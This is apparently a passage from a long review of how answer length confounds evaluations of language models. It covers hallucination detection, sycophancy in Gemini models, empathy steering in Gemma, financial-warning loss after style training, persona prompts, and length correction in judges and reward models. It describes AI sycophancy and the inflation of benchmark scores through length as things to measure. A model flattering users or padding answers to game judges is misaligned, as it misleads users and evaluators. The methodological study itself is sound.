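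Perplexity did much worse on errors that models had made by themselves. On 875 human-labeled answers from RAGTruth, its average AUROC was 0.584. The researchers also gave models only one retrieved passage per question, which often lacked the necessary fact. Perplexity then scored 0.285 and 0.200 in two of the combinations of model and dataset, which means the unsupported answers usually looked more certain than the supported ones. The second figure is imprecise because only 7 of its 100 answers were supported. A likely reason is that a model can replace the missing fact with a familiar one from its training. The model assigns such an answer a high probability whether or not the passage supports it, but assigns a low probability to a false date inserted into an otherwise accurate answer.

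## Do measures of sycophancy, empathy and disclosure also follow length?

Some evaluations score how a model treats its users, such as whether it is sycophantic (tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy), how much empathy it expresses, or whether it discloses a risk. Length can affect these scores even if the evaluation instrument has no length bias, because a longer answer has more room for praise, sympathy or a warning.

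The hallucination labels in RAGTruth had the same weakness, because a longer output had more chances to contain an unsupported passage. If a developer trains a model to write less, its sycophancy score may fall even though its tendency to flatter hasn't changed. In an evaluation that scores whether a required warning is present, the same training may make the model seem less responsible.

Measuring a share instead of a count removes some of the effect of length. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) defines sycophancy as giving a larger share of considerations that support a person's initial leaning than that oppose it. An answer with three supporting points out of four has a share of 75%, as does one with six out of eight. Length could still matter if a model gives the supporting points first and includes objections only in longer answers.

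### Sycophancy in Gemini models

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini models on 350 prompts that invite sycophancy. Each model answered under three conditions: no special instruction, a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and a long reasoning procedure. A judge model then scored the 8,830 answers from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic support for a false or harmful premise).

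The study did not control for length, but Keough checked how length related to the scores in a sample of 1,200 answers. The table gives rank correlations for the whole sample and for three of the seven prompt categories.

| Prompts | Correlation of length with sycophancy |
|---|---|
| All categories | +0.178 |
| The user claims authority to back a false statement | +0.548 |
| The user proposes something unethical | +0.510 |
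| The user demands praise | −0.163 |

The correlation was positive in the other four categories. The overall correlation of +0.178 understates the relationship with length in some categories. It corresponds to about 3% of the variation in the ranks, compared with 30% and 26% in the two categories with the strongest correlations.

Either the judge scores answers higher for being longer, or sycophantic answers need more words. The second explanation is easy to believe for unethical proposals, because a model can refuse in one sentence but needs several paragraphs to help with a plan.

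The negative correlation for demands for praise suggests that length alone does not explain the scores. The most sycophantic answers in this category were short and effusive. A judge that responded only to length would have scored longer answers higher here too.

However, the judge may still have some length bias. If short, gushing answers really are the most sycophantic, an unbiased judge might have produced a correlation well below −0.163, and a preference for length could have raised it. The correlation also has a standard error of about 0.08, because demands for praise make up about 14% of the full set and the sample probably contained around 170 of these answers. But even a correlation of zero would be hard to reconcile with a judge that scored answers only by length.

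Keough does not answer the question, and could not have answered it from these data, because the correlations within categories still mix different models and instructions, either of which could affect both length and sycophancy. For example, the long reasoning procedure, which required models to write out their checks before answering, lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.42. If the checks counted toward length, they made some of the least sycophantic answers long and hid part of the correlation. Keough advises readers to treat the average scores for each category as partly confounded with length, and suggests that a decisive study would fix length in advance.

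The link with length may not extend to other measures of sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) classified answers from models that handle images as sycophantic or not. Sycophancy correlated weakly with the length of the model's reasoning, and the sign of the correlation changed between models and conditions. This is compatible with Keough's result, because reasoning length may differ from answer length.

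A sycophancy score can also follow a feature other than length. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes receptiveness, which is engaging with another person's view, from deferring to that view, and reports a correlation of 0.67 between social sycophancy and receptiveness scores. Participants also preferred replies that had been made more receptive by rewriting, and this preference remained after a regression adjusted for small differences in word count. A sycophancy score could therefore pass a length check and still penalize a model for engaging with the user.

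### Two instruments for empathy

Keough also had three more judge models score the 1,200 answers. Extra judges help reduce the effect of length only if their length biases differ. A study of empathy shows how adding a measure with a different bias can help.

Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over texts that show a quality and over texts that lack it. The difference between the averages is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with that quality. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) found such directions for two parts of empathy: recognizing what a person is going through (cognitive empathy) and responding with feeling (affective empathy). It then tested whether changing the activity along these directions changed how empathetic the model's answers were.

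Jisun removed the recognition direction from every layer of Gemma-2-9b while the model answered 50 prompts. For comparison, the model answered the same prompts with each of five random directions removed. Removing the recognition direction lowered the scores for cognitive empathy, but it also shortened the answers from an average of 100 words to 66, so the shorter length could explain the lower scores.

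GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 7, and a small classifier trained on Reddit replies that people had labeled for empathy scored them from 0 to 2. The table shows the change in cognitive empathy before and after regression adjustment.

| Held fixed | GPT-4o judge (1–7) | Classifier (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Length | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Length and prompt | −0.13 | −0.19 |

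The judge gave about 0.0067 points for each extra word, so the 34 missing words account for 0.23 of the 0.40-point drop in its scores. With length and prompt both held fixed, the remaining drop was not significant (95% interval −0.35 to +0.08). The classifier's scores did not rise with length, and their drop was almost the same with both held fixed (95% interval −0.35 to −0.03).

The classifier is insensitive to length because it reads only the first 64 tokens of a reply, or roughly 50 words. The average answer was longer than that in both conditions, so the passages it read were usually about the same length.

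With the judge alone, Jisun could not have told whether the adjustment had removed a length bias or a real loss of empathy, since expressing understanding takes words. The classifier showed a drop before any adjustment, which a preference for length cannot explain. A second instrument can help even if it is no better than the first, as long as it doesn't share the suspected bias. Researchers also need to measure that bias on the task in question, because GPT-4o showed almost no preference for padded answers under the basic prompt in Soumik's test but clearly favored longer responses here.

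The classifier ignores everything after about the first 50 words of an answer, so it can't distinguish expressions of understanding that disappeared from those that moved to a later part. It also gave none of 617 test replies the middle of its three cognitive grades, so in practice it sorts replies into two groups.

Jisun ran positive controls to find out what the classifier could detect. The classifier scored Gemma's answers to emotional prompts 0.21 points higher on average than Gemma's answers to neutral ones, so a drop of 0.20 is about the size of a difference it is known to detect. It did worse on 16 pairs of equally warm replies where only one reply in each pair showed a specific understanding of the person. It ranked that reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

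The two instruments' results differ less than the significance tests suggest, because the judge's interval includes drops of up to 0.35 points. It is also unknown whether people would notice the difference. Jisun recruited six volunteers and first gave them pairs in which one reply was deliberately warmer. They chose the warmer reply in only 23 of 42 decisions, so Jisun did not treat their verdicts on the models' answers as evidence of no effect.

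### Assigned lengths and financial warnings

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by telling the model how much to write. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three models wrote supportive replies of 100 to 150 words, and people rated them for empathy alongside human replies. The word range keeps the models' replies similar in length, but a single range cannot show how the ratings depend on length.

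Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, assigned several answer lengths to study a side effect of training. Han had trained a model to write short, plain Korean without lists or headings, which cut its median answer from roughly 1,500 characters to 152. The trained model also gave fewer of the warnings that Korean industry rules recommend for discussions of investments, such as the warning that the investor may lose the principal.

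Two detectors searched the answers for the warnings that each question required. The strict one looked for wording close to the official rules, and the loose one accepted broader phrasing. The share of required warnings detected fell from 27.6% to 6.1% with the strict detector and from 36.4% to 14.0% with the loose one, a drop of about 22 percentage points in each case.

Han first tried a regression that controlled for the logarithm of length. This reversed the result, implying that the style-trained model would give more warnings than the original at equal length. Han rejected this estimate because the training had changed the length of the answers, which made length a mediator. The two models' typical answers also barely overlapped in length, which makes a regression unreliable.

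Han then instructed the models to write answers of about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Every model answered the same 192 prompts at each target length. The table shows the difference from the original model in percentage points. It includes a version that Han had given compliance training, which is further training to give the warnings.

| Assigned length (characters) | Style training: loose | Style training: strict | Compliance training: loose | Compliance training: strict |
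|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +59.7 | +61.5 |
| 200 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +70.7 | +76.5 |
| 400 | −5.1 | −3.3 | +71.2 | +82.1 |
| 800 | −5.3 | −4.4 | +71.7 | +81.9 |

At 100 and 200 characters, the style-trained model did not differ significantly from the original. At 400 and 800 characters, the two differed by 3 to 5 points. Assigning length therefore reproduced most of the 22-point drop. Compliance training, by contrast, produced a large gain at every length.

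Assigned length is better evidence than observed length because the instruction sets the target before the model receives the question. When no length is assigned, a model may write more because the question is complicated or because the answer includes a warning, so long answers differ from short ones in ways that a regression on length can't fully remove. With assigned targets, the same questions appear at every length.

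To preserve this advantage, Han grouped answers by the length requested, even when the model missed the target. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. In a drug trial, they keep patients who stop taking the drug in their original group, because those who stop may be sicker than those who continue. Similarly, grouping answers by their actual length would again let the model's behavior affect which group each answer falls into.

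However, models given the same length target may still write different amounts. At the 800-character target, the original model's median answer was 1,062 characters and the compliance-trained model's was 620. The compliance-trained model gave far more warnings despite writing much less, so length cannot explain its gain. But if the style-trained model also wrote less than the original at this target, length could still explain some of its remaining 5-point gap.

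Han also gave the models a generous token limit, because cutting answers off could have deleted warnings at the end.

The experiment shows that shorter answers are enough to produce most of the loss, but it doesn't show that the training caused the loss by shortening the answers. The cause matters little to an investor who never sees the warning, but a developer may be able to recover most of the warnings by asking for longer answers.

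Both detectors measured a similar drop in percentage points, but they did not work equally well on every model. The strict detector found 67.5% of the warnings that the loose one found for the original model, 43.8% for the style-trained model and 98.6% for the compliance-trained one. As a result, style training removed 78% of the warnings by the strict detector's count and 62% by the loose one's. The detectors' results did not match more often with longer targets on the original or the style-trained model, so length alone doesn't explain the mismatch. Han did not check either detector against human judgments.

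Han also acknowledges that the stored records cannot prove which version of the model produced each set of disclosure answers. A mix-up seems unlikely, because median answer lengths in the original runs differed about thirteenfold between versions, as expected from their training.

### Controls during training

Length is harder to hold constant when it is the length of the training examples. Han also tested the models on 8,139 ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right response is that the answer is unknown. Averaged over three training runs, the style-trained model gave a definite answer 0.8 points more often than the original. A version trained on the same prompts but with long, unedited answers did so 1.5 points less often.

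To test whether short training examples caused the difference, Han cut the long ones to the length of the style examples. The resulting models fell in between, at −0.5 points. But the cuts also reduced the share of examples with a hedge from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with a clarifying question from 33.7% to 8.7%. The models also did not learn to write briefly from the shortened examples, and their median answers were still about 1,300 characters long. Another set of examples was short but kept the hedges. Three training runs on it gave −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points, which is too inconsistent to identify a cause.

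The correlation between median answer length and the change in answer rate is misleadingly strong. It was −0.965 across the six style-trained and unedited-answer models, but nearly all of the variation in length came from the gap between the two groups, so it mostly reflects the difference between those groups. Among the three style-trained models, those with longer answers gave definite answers more often, which is the opposite of the overall pattern.

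Training a model without the style being tested is still a useful control, because it shows what the rest of the training does. Earlier research had reported that training models to sound warmer made them less reliable. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 after training on either version, so the warm tone did not cause that loss.

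Only the warm version raised Llama's empathy score, from 3.47 to 4.28, while the original answers lowered it to 3.25. This comparison rules out the conversations themselves as the cause of the gain, but not length. The judge, GPT-4o, rewarded extra words in Jisun's experiment, so some of the gain could have come from length if the warm model also wrote more.

Training a model to write shorter answers can also change its other behavior unintentionally. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for each token. Its answers became shorter but also more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

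### Persona prompts

Users often assign a model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and this tends to make its answers longer. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role and wrote a second version of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions in conversations of up to five turns. A judge model scored most qualities with checklists, and a program checked explicit constraints such as a word count or a ban on commas.

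The researchers controlled for length in the four Qwen models, whose answers lengthened the most. They compared pairs in which the persona answer was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and separately ran a regression on the difference in log length. The table gives the persona's effect on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | All pairs | Matched length | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
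| Procedural completeness | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Correctness of domain claims | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

The gains in expert depth and procedural completeness shrank by at least half but remained, while the apparent increase in unsupported details, such as invented statistics and citations, disappeared. Ji and colleagues treat length as a mediator here. The persona makes the model elaborate, which gives it more chances to invent something, so users may still encounter more unsupported details.

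Matching left most of the gains in correctness and consistency in place, but the regression removed about two thirds of each. The matched pairs may be unusual, and the regression depends on its assumed curve, so it is hard to say how much of either gain is due to length.

Disagreement between judges is another reason to distrust the gains in correctness and consistency. Four judge models scored the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. The Qwen and Gemini judges found small gains on both measures, while the GPT and Claude judges found losses. All four found gains in expert depth and procedural completeness, although the gain Claude found in expert depth was only 0.05. This check did not control for length, so it doesn't show whether the other judges would still find gains between answers of equal length.

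Personas had their strongest effect on whether models followed explicit constraints. In all eight models, they lowered the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint by 17 to 30 percentage points. In a regression on about 33,000 individual constraint checks, the odds ratio for meeting a constraint with a persona versus without one was 0.124 before adjusting for length and 0.127 after. If a model met a constraint 90% of the time without a persona, it would meet it about 52.7% of the time with one under the first ratio and 53.3% under the second, so length explains almost none of the decline.

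Extra text can still cause individual failures. In one example, the user asked for a search pattern for German salary data and banned commas. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it added an explanation that contained four commas. But such cases can't account for most of the decline, because it also appeared in the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, whose answers grew much less than Qwen's.

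### Which findings survived

Each of the four main studies found a change in behavior that length might have explained.

| Finding | Deciding control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models are more sycophantic on some kinds of prompt | None; correlations only | Unresolved |
| Removing a direction lowers Gemma's cognitive empathy | A second instrument | Survives on the classifier, not on the judge |
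| Style training removes financial warnings | Assigned length | Mostly explained by length |
| Compliance training adds financial warnings | Assigned length | Survives at every length |
| Personas add expert depth | Matching and regression | Smaller, but survives |
| Personas add unsupported details | Matching and regression | Disappears |
| Personas reduce compliance with constraints | Regression, with scoring by a program | Survives almost unchanged |

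The results that relied least on statistical adjustment are the easiest to trust. The compliance-trained model gave more warnings while writing less, and a program that counts commas is not biased toward long answers. The sycophancy result is the weakest because the study did not assign answer lengths and no measure in it was known to be unaffected by length.

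## When does controlling for length give the wrong answer?

Length explained most of the missing financial warnings in Han's experiment, but a difference can matter even when length explains it. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to subtract the effect of length from a score.

One side holds that people want correct and useful content and don't care about word count. This side can also argue that developers can easily exploit length, since one sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw AlpacaEval score by 41 points.

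Critics of length control argue that longer answers often say more. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that length legitimately influences people's preferences, and that its influence depends on the question. In their examples, someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one. If they are right, subtracting the same amount per word from every answer's score penalizes useful content as well as padding.

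### Confounder or mediator

Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator" in their work on AlpacaEval. They use a regression to try to isolate the system's direct effect on the score, through the quality of its answers.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), which presents the style-control analysis that LMSYS published in August 2024, calls length a confounding variable. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes another leaderboard based on human votes, also lists response length as a confounding factor, along with formatting and loading time.

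Strictly speaking, length can't confound a comparison between systems, because an answer has no length until a system has written it. Li and colleagues call length a confounder, but admit that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Their usage makes more sense given that they want to measure substance. They imagine an accurate model that writes tersely and a less accurate one that writes long, flowery answers. If voters reward the flowery answers, the raw ranking doesn't show which model is more accurate.

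*Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) explains that mediation and confounding are statistically identical. In both cases, the researcher adds a third variable to the analysis and measures how much the original relationship changes. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the data alone, so they need to know what causes what.

If length is a confounder, the raw score is misleading and the adjusted score improves on it. If length is a mediator, the raw score correctly measures the total effect of switching systems on the judge's verdicts, and the adjusted score measures only the effect that would remain if both systems wrote equally long answers. Dubois and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their method assumes that the reader wants to compare systems as if their answers had the same length.

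Epidemiologists call it overadjustment bias when adjusting for a variable makes an estimate worse. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can make an effect look too large or give it the wrong sign, although epidemiologists often expect the adjusted effect to be too small. In the paper's simulated example, higher education raises a woman's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points, but the estimate is 13 points after adjusting for smoking. Educated women smoke less, which lowers their risk, and the adjustment removes that benefit while leaving everything that raises the risk.

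Controlling for length can give the wrong answer when the length itself makes responses worse. Suppose a new chatbot gives better advice than the old one but buries it in long answers, and users mark it down for that. Adjusting for length removes this deserved penalty and makes the chatbot look better than its users find it.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge model gives one point for each correct fact. System A gives four facts in 200 words and scores 4. System B gives two facts in 100 words and scores 2. If each fact takes about 50 words to state, a regression on many such answers will find that scores rise by 1/50, or 0.02 points, per word. Adjusting A's score to B's length then gives

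4 − 0.02 × (200 − 100) = 2

The two systems now tie, although A gave twice as many facts and the judge had no length bias. The slope of 0.02 was the value of each fact divided by the number of words needed to state it. Smit and colleagues point out that when an effect acts entirely through one mediator, adjusting for that mediator makes the estimated effect exactly zero.

The tie is still the correct answer to a narrower question, which is whether A fits more facts than B into the same number of words. If A had only 100 words, it would presumably have room for only two facts. This could matter to a developer with a strict word limit, but a patient who needs all four facts is better off with A.

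Now suppose A gives only the same two facts as B and fills the other 100 words with padding. A different judge gives one point for every 50 words that sound informative, whether or not they contain a fact. The table shows how this judge would score three versions of A's answer.

| Answer | Correct facts | Words | Judge's score | Adjusted score | Deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
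| A, all the extra words state facts | 4 | 200 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A, half the extra words state facts | 3 | 200 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A, all the extra words are filler | 2 | 200 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The adjustment is right only when all the extra words are filler. But the three versions of A have the same length and the same score, so nobody can work out from those two numbers alone which version A wrote. Someone has to examine the text, for example by counting the facts, or by deleting the suspected filler and scoring the answer again. Soumik avoided the problem by deciding in advance which texts would gain only words and which would lose content.

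Real benchmarks probably fall between these extremes. In the clinical benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, for example, some of the slope probably reflects correct interpretations that take extra words to state.

### Reward models that overcorrect

Bu and colleagues looked for over-adjustment in reward models. They trained models on people's choices between two answers to a question, once without a correction and once with each of two existing methods for removing length bias: Bal, which changes the training data, and ODIN, which changes the model so that it learns length and quality separately. The table also includes their own method, which adds a component that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count.

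| Reward model | Agreement with people | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Bal | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both existing corrections reduced errors when people chose the shorter answer but more than doubled them when people chose the longer one. Overall agreement fell. Bu and colleagues conclude that the corrections suppress a legitimate preference.

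The fall in agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the people may have had a length bias too. If some of them chose long answers that merely looked thorough, a reward model that ignores length should disagree with them. The uncorrected model's error rates imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore have agreed with people nearly as often as the uncorrected model did, and slightly more often than ODIN.

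There is better evidence for the adaptive method. The researchers used each reward model to train a chatbot and had GPT-4o compare the chatbots' answers. The chatbot trained with the adaptive method won 37% of its comparisons with the one trained without a correction and lost 28%, even though its answers were about 13% shorter on average. If GPT-4o prefers longer answers, that would have put the adaptive method's chatbot at a disadvantage. Such a preference could, however, explain why the chatbot trained with Bal won only 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%, since its answers were less than half as long as its opponent's.

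An arithmetic answer is right or wrong at any length, so researchers don't have to decide what people ought to prefer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. The researchers accepted some sensitivity to length, as long as wordiness alone didn't make a reward model choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

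An older reward model showed the familiar bias toward length. It did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length from the training data, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. If the Llama model introduced mistakes while expanding the answers, some of the lower scores were justified. Even so, the result suggests that a length correction can replace a bias toward long answers with a bias against them.

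### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate what length contributes from everything else. They divide the quality of an answer, as a particular judge sees it, into two parts:

- Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length.
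- Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much varied and unpredictable content the text has, given the instruction. It tends to grow with length.

They assume that quality is proportional to the sum of the two, and that the judge prefers the higher-quality answer. On this account, judges reward information, which longer answers usually contain more of, rather than length itself.

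To test desirability, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details, while keeping the measured information about the same. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred its ordinary answers to all of these. It also preferred an ordinary answer to the same answer repeated three times, which adds no information. To test information mass, they asked for concise and detailed answers without mentioning any other quality. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

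These experiments show that desirability and entropy both affect the verdict, but not that their effects are additive. Desirability is a probability and entropy is not, so adding them requires a weight that the formula doesn't include. Hu and colleagues also report that information helps when nothing else is wrong with the answer, which seems more like an interaction than a sum. For example, a toxic answer probably doesn't improve when it becomes more detailed.

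Information also differs from quality, since a false detail can add as much entropy as a true one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judge models on pairs of answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on the original data, where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that 32% to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges seem to have relied largely on which answer was more informative.

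### Matching the reference answer

Hu and colleagues used their theory to design AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a system's answer with the reference in the same band.

The table gives win rates for GPT-4 when prompted to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical (the "enhanced" prompt). People judged the answers against both the usual AlpacaEval reference and the length-matched one.

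| Prompt | Usual reference: people | Usual reference: judge | AlpacaEval's length-corrected score | Matched reference: people | Matched reference: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The judge's win rates were within about one point of people's with matched references, compared with 3 to 5 points with the usual reference. Hu and colleagues also argue that AlpacaEval's length correction is unreliable, because its scores differ from people's by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair because the people were comparing answers of different lengths, while the correction estimates what would happen at equal length. The corrected scores differ from people's votes on the matched answers by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, which is still worse than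 the judge with matched references but much better than Hu and colleagues suggest.

In the votes, people also liked detail as much as the judge did. With the usual reference, switching from the concise prompt to the detailed one raised the win rate by 51 points among people and 50 with the judge. With matched references, the same switch raised it by about 27 points for both. Matching therefore removed only about half of the preference, possibly because two answers in the same band can still differ by almost 200 words.

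AdapAlpaca gave a plausible result for direct preference optimization, a common method of training on human preferences that also tends to lengthen answers. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of TÜLU 2 before and after this training. The model's win rate rose by 4.7 to 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 to 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained after matching for length.

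The method assumes that GPT-4 can write an equally good answer at any requested length, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge may be false. The problem appears in one of their examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive and the tested system answered in more than 500 words. GPT-4 preferred this answer to the much shorter usual reference, but people preferred the reference. When the reference was also long, GPT-4 and the people agreed, which Hu and colleagues count as a success for matching. But people had noticed that the answer was far too long for the question, and comparing it with another overlong answer can't reveal that fault.

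### Reversing the length order

Researchers can reverse which answer is longer instead of matching lengths. *JudgmentBench* had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, with instructions on how much depth, precision, completeness and other qualities to aim for at each level. The better answers were longer on average in all 30 tasks, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Some of the extra length may be unavoidable, since good legal work covers exceptions and edge cases.

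The researchers kept each excellent answer and replaced the weaker one with a longer version. If an excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 2 × 1,000 − 600 = 1,400 words, 400 more than the excellent answer instead of 400 fewer. The model received the same instructions about quality as before, plus the target length. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the new pairs.

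| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer preferred, original lengths | Excellent answer preferred, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the reversal, the lawyers preferred the supposedly weaker answer more often than not. To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the contribution of length and Q is the contribution of everything else, in percentage points,

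- original lengths: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- reversed lengths: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%.

*JudgmentBench* does not call this 66% a length bias, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis. Completeness was one of the qualities that defined the levels, and a model given 800 more words may well cover points it had left out. If so, the lawyers were right to prefer the longer version. Rewriting an answer to a target length can also change its quality in other ways. The experiment shows that the lawyers' preference depended heavily on length or on something that came with the extra words, but it can't show which.

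Nobody tested the assumption of symmetry either. One test would be to ask for excellent answers the same length as the original weak ones and see whether they still win.

The reversal also suggests why the lawyers' original preference had not clearly grown with the difference in length. According to *JudgmentBench*, they may have responded to which answer was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

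### A length explanation that failed

Existing data can also suggest that length is the explanation when it isn't. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method for finding social bias inside a language model. The method scores the model's attention heads, small components that help determine which earlier words the model draws on as it writes. It looks for heads that are more active in unfair answers than in fair ones, in order to switch them off.

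Two models answered 60 questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. An answer counted as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined to. Picking a group takes a word or two, while declining usually takes an explanation, so the heads might have been responding to short answers rather than unfair ones.

To check, Alam scored the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.950 for Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.768 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the heads linked to unfair answers were largely the ones linked to short answers. Four other correlational controls supported the length explanation.

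Alam then ran an experiment to separate length from fairness. Alam kept the same questions and the same ten suspect heads, but used two new prompts to ask for either a choice with a detailed explanation or one short sentence. This produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that had been missing. The table shows how the heads' score correlated with length and with the unfair label under each prompt.

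| Prompt | Labeled answers | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Across all 220 answers, the correlation with length was −0.758, but most of it came from differences between the prompts. It again seemed to confirm the length explanation. Within individual prompts, the correlation with length was negative for some and near zero or positive for others, while the correlation with the label was positive for all of them.

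Across the prompts, the score tended to be high for the shortest answers, at about 10 tokens, and for the longest, at about 384, but low for those in between, at about 165. A head that responded to length could not produce that pattern. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score, compared with 43% for length alone and 27% for the label alone. Alam considers the short-sentence prompt decisive, because length explained only 1% of the variation there, but this is weaker evidence than the pattern across prompts, since those answers averaged 10 tokens and length had little room to vary.

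Rejecting the length explanation did not show that the heads measure bias, because they could be responding to the names of social groups. In the short-sentence answers, the unfair label coincided with the mention of a social group in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the labeling rule looked for group names.

The earlier controls all agreed because they used answers in which length and fairness were nearly inseparable, so each new control repeated the same evidence. Alam, who had expected the experiment to confirm the length explanation, concludes that correlations can show that a measure is confounded but not what it is confounded with. Subtracting the effect of length in the original answers would also have removed the difference between fair and unfair ones, and a researcher could easily have taken the null result as proof that the heads measured length.
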